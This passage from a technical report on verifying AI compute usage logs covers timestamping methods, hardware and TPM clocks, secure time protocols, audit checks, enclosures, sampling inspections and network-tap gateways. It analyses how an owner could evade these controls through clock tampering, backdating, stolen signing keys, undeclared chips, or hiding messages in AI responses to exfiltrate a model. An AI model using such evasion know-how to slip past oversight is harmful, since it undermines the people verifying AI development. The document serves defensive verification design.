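A verifier who receives an anchor directly knows when it arrived, but a court or another state may suspect the verifier of lying about the time. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, proposed a service whose certificates are hard to backdate even if the service colludes with a client. Clients send only hashes, so the service never sees their documents.

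*Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* sets out the fields of such a certificate. Suppose a bank makes request 5,001, the log owner submits the fleet root (the hash covering all 10,000 logs) as request 5,002, and a university makes request 5,003. The owner's certificate contains:

- the request number, the time, the owner's identity and the fleet root
- the time, identity and hash from the bank's request
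- a hash of the information that linked the bank's request to the one before it.

The service signs the certificate and, once the university makes the next request, tells the owner who made it. A verifier who doubts the date can ask the university for its certificate, which contains the fleet root. To insert a different root at position 5,002, the service would have to alter a certificate that the university already holds. The links between certificates establish their order, and the stated time gives an approximate date.

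A dishonest service could still invent a long series of clients. Publishing the latest hash where many people keep copies prevents this, because nobody can change every copy. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used this method since 1995 and prints its hash in the *New York Times*, which libraries keep.

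In a later abstract, Haber and Stornetta say the scheme's security depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values remaining available. A printed hash therefore remains good evidence even after a quantum computer can forge the service's signatures.

### Authorities, beacons and ledgers

RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, defines a simpler service. A client sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. The tokens don't have to refer to one another, so a dishonest authority, or someone who has stolen its key, can backdate a token without contradicting any other token. A verifier can reduce this risk by requiring tokens from several independent authorities.

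A public randomness beacon publishes unpredictable numbers on a schedule. NIST's beacon issues 512 random bits every minute. The drand network, run jointly by several organisations, can issue a value every three seconds. The verifier has to trust that nobody gave the owner a value early. Hashing values from several beacons together helps, because the owner would need to get all of them early.

A public ledger such as Bitcoin can provide evidence of both the earliest and the latest time an entry could have been made. Its computers add a block of transactions about every ten minutes, and nobody can predict a block's hash. An entry that contains a block's hash must therefore have been made after that block, and a transaction that contains a log head shows that the head existed before the transaction's block. Bitcoin's computers check block times only loosely, accepting times up to two hours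 ahead of their own clocks.

The precision and cost figures below are typical values.

| Method | Bound on the entry's date | What the verifier must trust | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked timestamps | Latest time | The published hashes | A week, if publication is weekly and the service is dishonest | A service fee |
| RFC 3161 token | Latest time | The authority and its key | About a second | Free to a few cents |
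| Randomness beacon | Earliest time | That no value leaks early | Three seconds to a minute | Free |
| Public ledger | Either | That no group controls most of the network's computing power | An hour or two | One transaction fee, which many users can share |

The log owner can put all 10,000 chips under one fleet root, so hourly tokens from three authorities would take only 72 requests a day.

None of these methods rules out a fork, because an owner can get valid timestamps for both versions of a log. The verifier still needs consistency proofs and witnesses.

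### Clocks in hardware

Between outside timestamps, the logging processor has to keep its own time. Its clock counts the vibrations of an oscillator, usually a quartz crystal. Davis's *Time as an Attack Surface* lists temperature, unstable voltage, mechanical stress and ageing as causes of drift. Some oscillators compensate for temperature changes, and others keep the crystal in a small oven at a steady temperature.

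A common type of watch crystal is most accurate near 25°C and slows as it gets hotter or colder. At 85°C it runs about 122 parts per million slow, losing 10.6 seconds a day. An owner who controls the cooling could therefore make the clock fall minutes behind over a month without opening the device.

Physical access allows much larger changes. If the oscillator is on the circuit board, the owner can replace its output with a signal of any frequency, and the crystal's rated accuracy no longer applies. The designer should put the crystal inside the tamper-evident enclosure and compare it with a second oscillator on the die. On-die oscillators are often accurate only to about 1%, so this comparison would catch a large change in frequency but not a small one.

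A clock also needs power. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes a real-time clock covered by tamper detection, and lists batteries among the ways to keep the protections running without outside power. If the battery fails, the processor can use its last saved entry only as a lower bound on the present time. It should mark new entries as undated until it gets new outside evidence of the time.

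### The TPM's clock

A TPM, the trusted chip used in measured boot, can sign a reading of its own clock. The reading has five parts, which tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)*, the manual for a command-line tool, describes:

- **Time:** milliseconds since the TPM last powered up
- **Clock:** total milliseconds powered on since somebody last cleared the TPM
- **Reset count:** number of full resets since that clearing
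- **Restart count:** number of lesser interruptions, such as waking from sleep, since the last reset
- **Safe:** whether Clock is certain not to be repeating earlier values.

A presentation at the Linux Plumbers Conference, *A Ridiculiously Short Intro into Device Attestation*, shows a TPM that had been on for a total of 57 days, 8 hours and 52 minutes, with 17 power cycles. A verifier can't work out the date from these figures alone. If it had recorded a Clock value of zero exactly 60 days earlier, it could calculate that the machine had been off for about 2 days and 15 hours, provided the clock was accurate and nobody had adjusted it.

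Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) requires only that a TPM's Clock normally run within 15% of real time. Software with the right authorisation can speed Clock up, slow it down or set it forward, but cannot set it back. The log owner normally holds one of the authorisations, so the owner could postdate readings by setting Clock far into the future.

Clock can also fall behind. The TPM keeps the current value in temporary memory and saves it at intervals, for example about every four seconds. After a sudden power cut, Clock resumes from the saved value, so repeated cuts can hold it almost still. Each cut raises the reset count, and the Safe flag stays off until the TPM next saves Clock.

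Clearing the TPM sets the reset count to zero, and a full change of owner also sets Clock to zero. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a change of owner makes a signing key tied to that TPM unusable, so it can't sign new readings from the restarted clock. The verifier would need to register a new key and treat the change as if the chip had been replaced.

Trusted Computing Group promises that nobody can forge a timestamp from the past without physically attacking the TPM. Under the same condition, it promises that timestamps will correctly order events more than a millisecond apart, except around resets and restarts. The library's 2019 text recommends having outside services countersign some of the TPM's clock readings so that a verifier can estimate the dates in between. The library has since reached Version 185, dated March 2026 (Trusted Computing Group, *TPM 2.0 Library*, 2026).

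### Secure network time

Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), but an attacker on the network can forge ordinary NTP messages. *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol* (Franke, Sibold and colleagues, 2020) adds encryption keys and authentication. Network Time Security (NTS) has been an IETF Proposed Standard since September 2020.

Authentication doesn't stop the owner from delaying a message. Suppose chip 417's processor requests the time and gets a genuine reply 0.8 seconds later. NTP counts half of that delay, 0.4 seconds, for each direction. If the request arrived immediately and the owner's network held the reply for the full 0.8 seconds, the processor's clock will be 0.4 seconds slow.

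Franke and colleagues note that the error can't exceed half the round trip. NTP normally rejects a source whose total round trip is over one second, which limits the error to half a second. But the processor measures the round trip with its own clock, so an owner who can slow that clock can hide a longer delay.

NTS also has a problem at start-up. The processor must check that the time server's certificate hasn't expired, but it can't do this without knowing the date. Franke and colleagues suggest saving the time regularly and rejecting any certificate that expired before the last saved time. A logging processor could use the time of its latest entry as the saved time.

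A larger drawback for a usage log is that an NTS exchange can set the processor's clock but gives the verifier no independent evidence of the date. The server and client share the keys that authenticate the time messages, so the client could have made the reply itself.

Roughtime provides evidence of when an entry was made. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes a design in which a client sends a nonce and the server signs a reply that depends on it. The reply gives the time and a margin of error in whole seconds. The client knows the server's long-term public key in advance, so it doesn't need to know the date to check a certificate.

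The client queries at least three servers run by different parties. Each nonce after the first is a hash of the previous reply and some new random bytes, which proves the order of the replies. Suppose server A reports 14:00:10 and server B, queried next, reports 13:50:00, each with a margin of three seconds. At least one server must be wrong, and the client can prove this to anyone by showing the replies. The client goes through the servers twice in the same order, because a single pass would not reveal that B's clock was ahead of A's.

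Roughtime is not yet a finished standard. In July 2026, its draft was still with the RFC Editor, awaiting publication as an Experimental RFC. According to IETF (2026) minutes from that month, mismatched draft versions were hindering tests between different implementations. NTPv5, the next version of NTP, had not reached the working group's final review. Ladd and Dansarie warn that Roughtime's only signature scheme, Ed25519, would not be secure against quantum computers.

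### Using a time reply as an anchor

A Roughtime reply can establish a latest time for existing log entries and an earliest time for the next one. In this design, which is based on general principles, the logging processor hashes its log head with fresh random bytes and uses the result as the nonce in its Roughtime request. The signed reply shows that the log head existed by the stated time. The processor then includes the reply in its next entry, which shows that the entry was made after that time.

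Both conclusions hold even if the messages are delayed. Suppose the processor sends its request at 14:00, the server signs the reply at 14:10, and the owner holds the reply until 14:30. The entries covered by the request still came before 14:10, and the entry containing the reply came after 14:10. The delay only makes the times of the entries between 14:00 and 14:30 less certain, and the verifier can date those by the chip's own clock or the next reply.

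The owner has to keep the log head, the random bytes, the request and the reply, because the verifier needs all of them to repeat the check. Anyone with the server's public key can then repeat it years later, even if they did not witness the exchange.

### Thirty days offline

Once a chip loses contact, the uncertainty in its clock grows steadily. Ladd and Dansarie give the rule:

uncertainty = initial error + elapsed time × maximum rate error

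After 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), a clock with an initial error of 3 seconds and a crystal accurate to 20 ppm could be off by 3 + 2,592,000 × 0.00002, or about 55 seconds, in either direction.

The table leaves out the clock's initial error. The oscillator figures are typical engineering values. The last column shows how much work the example fleet could do at full speed in a period as long as the clock error.

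| Clock | Rate error | Error after 30 days | Fleet's work in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal in an oven | 0.05 ppm | 0.13 seconds | 2.6 × 10^18 operations |
| Temperature-compensated crystal | 2 ppm | 5 seconds | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| Ordinary crystal | 20 ppm | 52 seconds | 1.0 × 10^21 |
| Watch crystal at 85°C | 122 ppm | 5.3 minutes | 6.3 × 10^21 |
| On-die oscillator | 1% | 7.2 hours | 5.1 × 10^23 |
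| TPM at the edge of its permitted range | 15% | 4.5 days | 7.7 × 10^24 |

With an ordinary crystal, the owner could move compute equal to about 0.01% of the European threshold across a date boundary, compared with 77% for the least accurate permitted TPM clock. An ordinary crystal is therefore accurate enough for a month offline, provided the owner can't replace it or change its frequency.

### A scheme for connected chips

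The following design, also based on general principles, uses the hourly anchors of the running example:

1. At 14:00, the owner's server gives every logging processor a new value made from two public beacons. Each processor puts it in its next entry.
2. The processors record their own clock readings in the minute-by-minute entries. They sign a separate entry whenever they adjust the clock, giving the old and new times.
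3. At 15:00, each processor signs its hourly summary with some fresh random bytes, and the server combines the summaries into a fleet root.
4. The server sends this root to the verifier and the witnesses. It also uses the root to make the nonce for a first query to three Roughtime servers.
5. The server returns the replies to each processor with an inclusion proof, so that the processor can check that they cover its own summary. The processor adds the replies to its log.
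6. Once a day, the server puts the latest fleet root on a public ledger.

Entries made between 14:00 and 15:00 can then be placed within a one-hour window, even if the chip's clock is completely wrong. If the clock works correctly, a 20 ppm crystal drifts by only 0.07 seconds in that hour, so most of the uncertainty comes from the time servers' margins.

Querying three servers twice an hour takes 144 exchanges a day for the whole fleet. If every chip made its own queries, the fleet would need 1.44 million. The daily ledger record requires one transaction and doesn't depend on Ed25519 signatures, so it remains useful even if someone later learns to forge the time servers' replies.

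The processor should never turn its clock back. If a reply shows that the clock is fast, the processor can slow it until the times agree. Davis warns that small, persistent changes can stay within a system's normal tolerance, so the verifier should add up the recorded adjustments over months. If a clock always needs correcting in the same direction, its crystal may be faulty or its owner may be interfering with it.

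### A scheme for isolated sites

Some sites have no outside connection because their owners fear spying or sabotage. Inspectors can still date the log by carrying data in and out. For example, on 1 March an inspector brings in a fresh random value to be included in every chip's next entry, and takes away the current fleet root. On 31 March, the inspector collects the new root and compares the chips' clocks with an accurate reference.

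These visits prove only that the owner's processors made the new entries during those 30 days. The fleet could perform 5.1 × 10^25 operations in that time, five times the European threshold. If a rule changed on 15 March, the verifier would have to rely on the chips' clocks to decide which work came before the change.

Comparing the clocks at both visits limits how far off their readings could have been in between. If a clock with a 20 ppm crystal is correct on both dates and stayed within its rated accuracy throughout the month, its error at any moment in between is at most 26 seconds. The error would reach that limit if the clock gained time at the maximum rate for half the month and lost it at the same rate for the other half.

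A receive-only radio could pick up beacon values every hour without giving the site a way to send data out. This would stop the owner from preparing entries in advance and postdating them, but it would not stop backdating. An owner who stole the keys could wait until 30 March and rewrite the month's entries with all the correct beacon values.

To prevent that, the verifier can leave a sealed timestamping device at the site, with a battery, an oven-controlled crystal and its own signing key. The device receives the fleet root every hour, signs it with the time and keeps a copy. A month of roots takes up only 23 KB. It needs no outside connection, and the owner can inspect the device's design and watch its only cable.

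If two parties who distrust each other each supplied such a device, the owner would have to defeat both. At each visit, the inspectors check the seals, compare the clocks and collect the roots. A clock with an oven-controlled crystal should be off by about a tenth of a second after a month, so an error of several seconds needs an explanation. If both devices have stopped or somebody has broken their seals, the inspectors can rely only on the dates of their own visits, and the verifier can count the month's work against whichever period leaves the owner less room under the limit.

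## Auditing a log whose owner controls the machine

At an audit, the log owner supplies the log. The verifier brings evidence the owner couldn't alter: a list of chips, their public keys, and the anchors that arrived since the last audit. The verifier then checks the log against this evidence.

### The checks in order

The following procedure, based on general principles, audits chip 417's log for March, which has 44,640 minutes.

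1. Device list: the verifier compares the owner's list of chips with the manufacturer's sales records and the results of past inspections. Chip 417 is on all three.
2. Certificates: it checks that the manufacturer certified chip 417's public key, that the certificate is still valid, and that no other chip uses the same key.
3. Signatures: it checks the signature on every entry. The whole fleet made 446 million entries in March. At 10,000 signatures a second, one processor core would need about 12 hours.
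4. Chain: it recomputes the log heads from the entries.
5. Anchors: it compares those heads with the anchors that it and the witnesses hold. Of the 744 anchors due in March, 743 arrived. The one for 04:00 on 12 March is missing.
6. Counters: it sends the logging processor a nonce and asks for a signed copy of the current log head and monotonic counter. Both must match the newest entry. The work counter rose by 2,139,840 units in March, and never by more than 119 in a minute.
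7. Restarts: the log has one start entry, from 04:10 on 12 March. Its boot number is one higher than the last, it repeats the previous log head, and the work counter resumes at the value saved at 03:10.
8. Gaps: the log has 44,580 readings, 60 fewer than a full month. The missing hour ends at the restart, which also explains the missing anchor. The owner says that the chip was off for repairs. If it was secretly running, it did at most 7,128 units of work, or 0.3% of the month's total.
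9. Inspection: inspectors visit a random sample of chips and check their serial numbers, seals and enclosures.

Each check depends on the ones before it. The verifier can't rely on a valid signature without knowing that the key belongs to a chip on the list, and no later check can detect a chip that is missing from the list.

The list therefore needs sources outside the owner's control. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that the countries that make AI chips track each one through the supply chain, so that nobody can buy extra chips and under-report the total. Ansari considers a chip registry achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. Older chips are harder to cover because companies had already sold hundreds of thousands by 2023. Shavit notes that many of these lack the necessary security features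 and that governments may be unable to find them. Training runs small enough to fit on those chips could escape detection.

### What exposes each kind of tampering

| What the owner does | What exposes it | What the verifier must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Edits an entry | Invalid signature, or a head that doesn't match an anchor | The key is safe, or an anchor covers the entry |
| Reorders entries | Broken hash chain | The same |
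| Truncates the log | An anchor or a fresh signed head that is newer than the log's last entry | An anchor covers the missing entries, or the processor still has its state |
| Rolls back the processor | Monotonic counter, or an anchor newer than the restored state | The owner can't lower the counter |
| Forks the log | Two signed heads that conflict | Verifiers or witnesses compare heads |
| Backdates an entry | Anchors from the claimed date don't cover it | Someone independent received anchors at that time |
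| Drops an entry | Gap in the sequence numbers | The processor numbered the entry before the owner dropped it |
| Destroys the device | Reports stop | The chip is on the device list |
| Never logs the work | Nothing in the log; perhaps power readings, network traffic or an inspection | Some evidence exists outside the log |

### Work that the log can't reveal

No cryptographic check can show that an entry is missing if the logging processor never created it, or that a reading was already false when the processor recorded it. An owner might disconnect the processor from the operation counters, or run the accelerator while the processor is off. In the March example, the best evidence against the owner would be power meter data showing that chip 417 drew its usual 640 watts during the hour of supposed repairs.

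Undeclared chips also leave nothing in the log. At chip 417's usual pace, 400 of them would perform 10^25 operations in a year while drawing about a quarter of a megawatt. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can find undeclared data centres by their heat, but a site of this size would be hard to pick out. The chips might not need to be in one place. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies largely on whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence to find hidden sites.

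The owner can also delete entries made after the last anchor and blame the loss on a power cut or a ruined processor.

### How much work a silence can hide

The verifier can still limit what such a gap might conceal by assuming that every silent chip ran at full speed:

hidden work ≤ number of chips × peak rate × time since the last report

For 10,000 chips and one hour, this is 10,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 3,600, or about 7 × 10^22 operations.

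| Time since last report | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.2 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 1 hour | 7.1 × 10^22 | 7.1 × 10^23 |
| 1 day | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 5.1 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^26 |

If the example fleet reported monthly and used all its compute on one model, it could do five times the computation that triggers the European rules before anyone noticed a problem. With hourly reports, one missed report would hide less than 1% of that threshold.

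The formula also gives the longest safe interval between reports. If the verifier tolerates 10^23 hidden operations, or 1% of the threshold, 10,000 chips must report every 84 minutes. A fleet of 100,000 must report every eight minutes, and a fleet of a million every 50 seconds. Any grace period for late reports counts towards the interval.

Missed reports add up, because a developer can save a model at the end of one unreported hour and continue training in the next. About 140 unreported hours would be enough for 10^25 operations. If the verifier excused 1% of each chip's reports over a year, the owner could hide 62% of the threshold without breaking any rule.

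### When a missed report is a breach

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two ways to deal with a party that won't cooperate. The agreement can presume that the refusal conceals a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do, or it can make the refusal itself a violation. A compute log could use both. If a chip stopped reporting, the verifier would treat it as running at full speed until the owner accounted for the gap. The verifier would declare a breach if the owner had neither restored the reports nor produced the chip within, say, 48 hours.

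Chips also stop reporting for benign reasons. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this happens from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the example fleet would have about five a day, or 1,750 a year, so a rule that treated each one as a breach would be useless.

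Counting silent chips as if they were running at full speed adds little to the total. If every failed chip stayed silent for a day, this would add 3 × 10^23 operations a year, or 3% of the European threshold. The verifier can also watch for days when unusually many chips go silent. If failures were independent, 15 or more in one day would happen by chance about once in 19 years. In practice a broken server silences eight chips at once, so the verifier needs to know which chips share a server, a power supply or a network link.

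A cut cable could stop the whole fleet from reporting while the logging processors keep working. After a six-hour outage, the owner can deliver the late anchors and the complete log, and the verifier can withdraw the accusation if they pass every check. But an owner with stolen keys could have rewritten the entries during those six hours, so long or frequent outages should lead to an inspection.

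Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray flipping a bit. Treating every fault as cheating will make the agreement collapse, but detection deters no one if the owner can dismiss every anomaly as a fault. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, and having the parties agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

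### What a stolen key allows

If the owner has chip 417's signing key, they can replace the logging processor with an ordinary program. The program signs a plausible reading every minute and an anchor every hour, so no report is late or missing. The chip could run at full speed while its log showed the usual 40%, which would hide 3.7 × 10^22 operations a year. The owner would need to do this with 267 chips to hide 10^25 operations a year.

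Anchors and forward security still protect the older entries, and the stolen key is useless for chip 418 if every chip has its own key. Theft of the manufacturer's certification key would be much more serious, because the thief could certify keys for logging processors that exist only as software. The verifier can guard against this by accepting only keys that the manufacturer listed before the chips left the factory.

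A log signed with a stolen key passes every cryptographic check, so the verifier has to compare it with what the physical chip is doing. Monfared and colleagues propose one method that needs no trusted hardware. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, such as a series of large matrix multiplications on random data, and times the answer. A chip that is reported idle but is busy with something else will answer late. They treat a late answer as an indication of use, not proof. An owner could pause the hidden job whenever a puzzle arrived, so occasional puzzles would slow that job only slightly.

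### Enclosures and seals

Enclosures make keys harder to steal and leave evidence of the attempt. Petrie and Aarne describe walls that contain a fine mesh of conductors. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance, and a sensor then triggers an alarm or erases the keys. The sensor needs a battery to keep working when the owner cuts the power.

Another design derives the signing key from the mesh's electrical properties, so breaking the mesh destroys the key. This works without a battery, but generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to catch some attacks. The key is also exposed in the chip's circuits whenever the processor uses it.

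Accelerators are hard to enclose because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for one Nvidia B200. Air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall, and every opening is a possible way in. A large enclosure is easier to install, but a single break-in exposes every chip inside, and it has to be opened more often for repairs. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, an enclosure around a single chip would need opening every 5.7 years on average, and one around a 72-chip rack every 29 days. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that a rack can stay closed after a few failures.

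In April 2025, only four devices on sale had the highest physical security rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures. They can't estimate the cost per device, which matters a great deal to an owner who needs 267 keys.

Seals and cameras are cheaper, and nuclear inspectors already use them. People reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but defeating them unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's chips would be much harder. Seals also help the verifier work out when a theft happened, and therefore which log entries to doubt.

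### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors can't examine 10,000 chips closely, but they don't need to. If a fraction p of the chips is altered and inspectors examine n at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the chips have been altered, 300 random inspections have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so 300 inspections would work almost as well for a million chips.

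The table assumes that each altered chip runs at full speed for a year and reports 40%.

| Altered chips | Work hidden in a year | Chance that 300 inspections find one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 3.7 × 10^23 | 26% |
| 100 (1%) | 3.7 × 10^24 | 95% |
| 267 (2.7%) | 1.0 × 10^25 | 99.97% |

An owner who alters only ten chips will probably escape, but can hide only 4% of the threshold.

These figures also assume that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 altered chips falls from 95% to 78%, and they would need to inspect 598 chips to bring it back to 95%. Even inspecting all 10,000 chips would not reveal a backdoor that was built into every chip at the factory and that no inspector can see.

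The owner may also try to keep altered chips out of the sample. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating company to report some of them as lost. If 1% of the fleet is altered, a sample of 300 contains three altered chips on average, and the owner might say that all three had broken down. With five failures a day and two days for each repair, only about ten of the 10,000 chips should be out of service at any time. The chance that an honest owner's sample would include three or more of those is about 0.4%. The owner should also have to keep broken chips for inspection.

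The choice of chips must be unpredictable, and the owner will want to know that the verifier isn't targeting particular machines. A public randomness beacon can meet both needs. The owner first commits to a list of every chip's location, and the next beacon value then determines which chips the inspectors visit. Spreading the visits over the year, at 25 a month, also prevents the owner from knowing when it is safe to tamper.

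Ansari points out that physical inspection takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The log covers every minute but can't show that its own hardware is intact, so the two methods complement each other.

### Trusted chips or network taps

Everything so far depends on a logging processor that both sides trust. Cankaya argues that building such chips for rival states should be a much lower research priority. Researchers have made hardware trojans, or hidden malicious circuits, by changing only the chemical doping of the silicon, which adds no components. Even an electron microscope will almost never reveal them. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

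Petrie and Aarne's earlier work offers a partial answer: a guarantee processor with a public design, which inspectors could compare with scans of randomly chosen chips. A scan might miss a doping trojan, so Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, which would force the owner to corrupt two of them. However, a single corrupt processor might be able to sabotage the accelerator.

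MIRI's draft and the design by Cankaya and colleagues, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, collect the evidence outside the accelerator instead. The Oxford design puts a gateway on every link between the data centre and the outside world. For each packet of data, the gateway does the following:

1. It overwrites the parts of the packet's header where the owner could hide a message. The replacement values come from random numbers that both parties contribute, so neither can choose them.
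2. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.
3. It hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes.

A passive splitter divides the light in an optical fibre and gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the owner can confirm that only hashes leave the building. The splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, which either side can inspect under a microscope.

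The owner stores the traffic. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner must produce the matching data. In MIRI's version, the data goes into an isolated room in the data centre with at least three computer systems, including one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each system reruns the AI work that supposedly produced the traffic, and a result leaves the room only if all of them agree, so no party has to trust a rival's processor.

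The hashes serve the same purpose as anchors, but they arrive continuously, so the owner can delete almost no recent history undetected. If someone switches off the monitoring equipment, the verifier notices that the hashes have stopped.

However, the gateway has a serious gap as a replacement for a compute log. Cankaya and colleagues state that it doesn't directly prevent hidden work and only makes the results hard to take out. Someone could train a model inside for weeks without sending anything through the gateway. The design also requires a guarded site with no other way to send data out, such as a radio link or a signal on the power lines.

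Some data can still leak through the gateway inside ordinary AI responses. Reruns don't always reproduce a response exactly, and an owner could hide messages in the small differences, at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 busy GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the example fleet would need about 46 days. Their main remedy is to make AI responses exactly reproducible, which recent work suggests is possible with little loss of speed.

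Supporters of network taps can reply that a secret model is of little use if its answers can't leave the building, and that answers from an undeclared model would fail the rerun. Taps could also be deployed sooner. Cankaya wants a system that operators can fit to existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts already on sale, whereas accelerators with built-in logging would take years to replace the old ones. But nobody has yet tested the gateway in hardware.

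The trusted chip has the advantage when the rule concerns an amount of computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects on-chip features eventually to give the smallest margin of error, while taps may be the best way to make existing chips verifiable. Cankaya doubts that compute totals are enough to detect covert AI development, because they reveal so little about the work. A verifier may need both kinds of evidence, and Harack and colleagues conclude that verification tools often have to compensate for one another's weaknesses.

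Suppose chip 417 helps serve a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, using the usual estimate of two operations per parameter. If the tapped traffic shows 2,000 tokens a second for each chip, the responses account for 24 units of work a minute. If the log shows 48, the owner must explain the other 24, perhaps as the work of reading users' prompts, and the verifier can test that explanation by rerunning a sample of requests. If the log shows only 12, either it is false or a chip that isn't on the list produced some of the responses.
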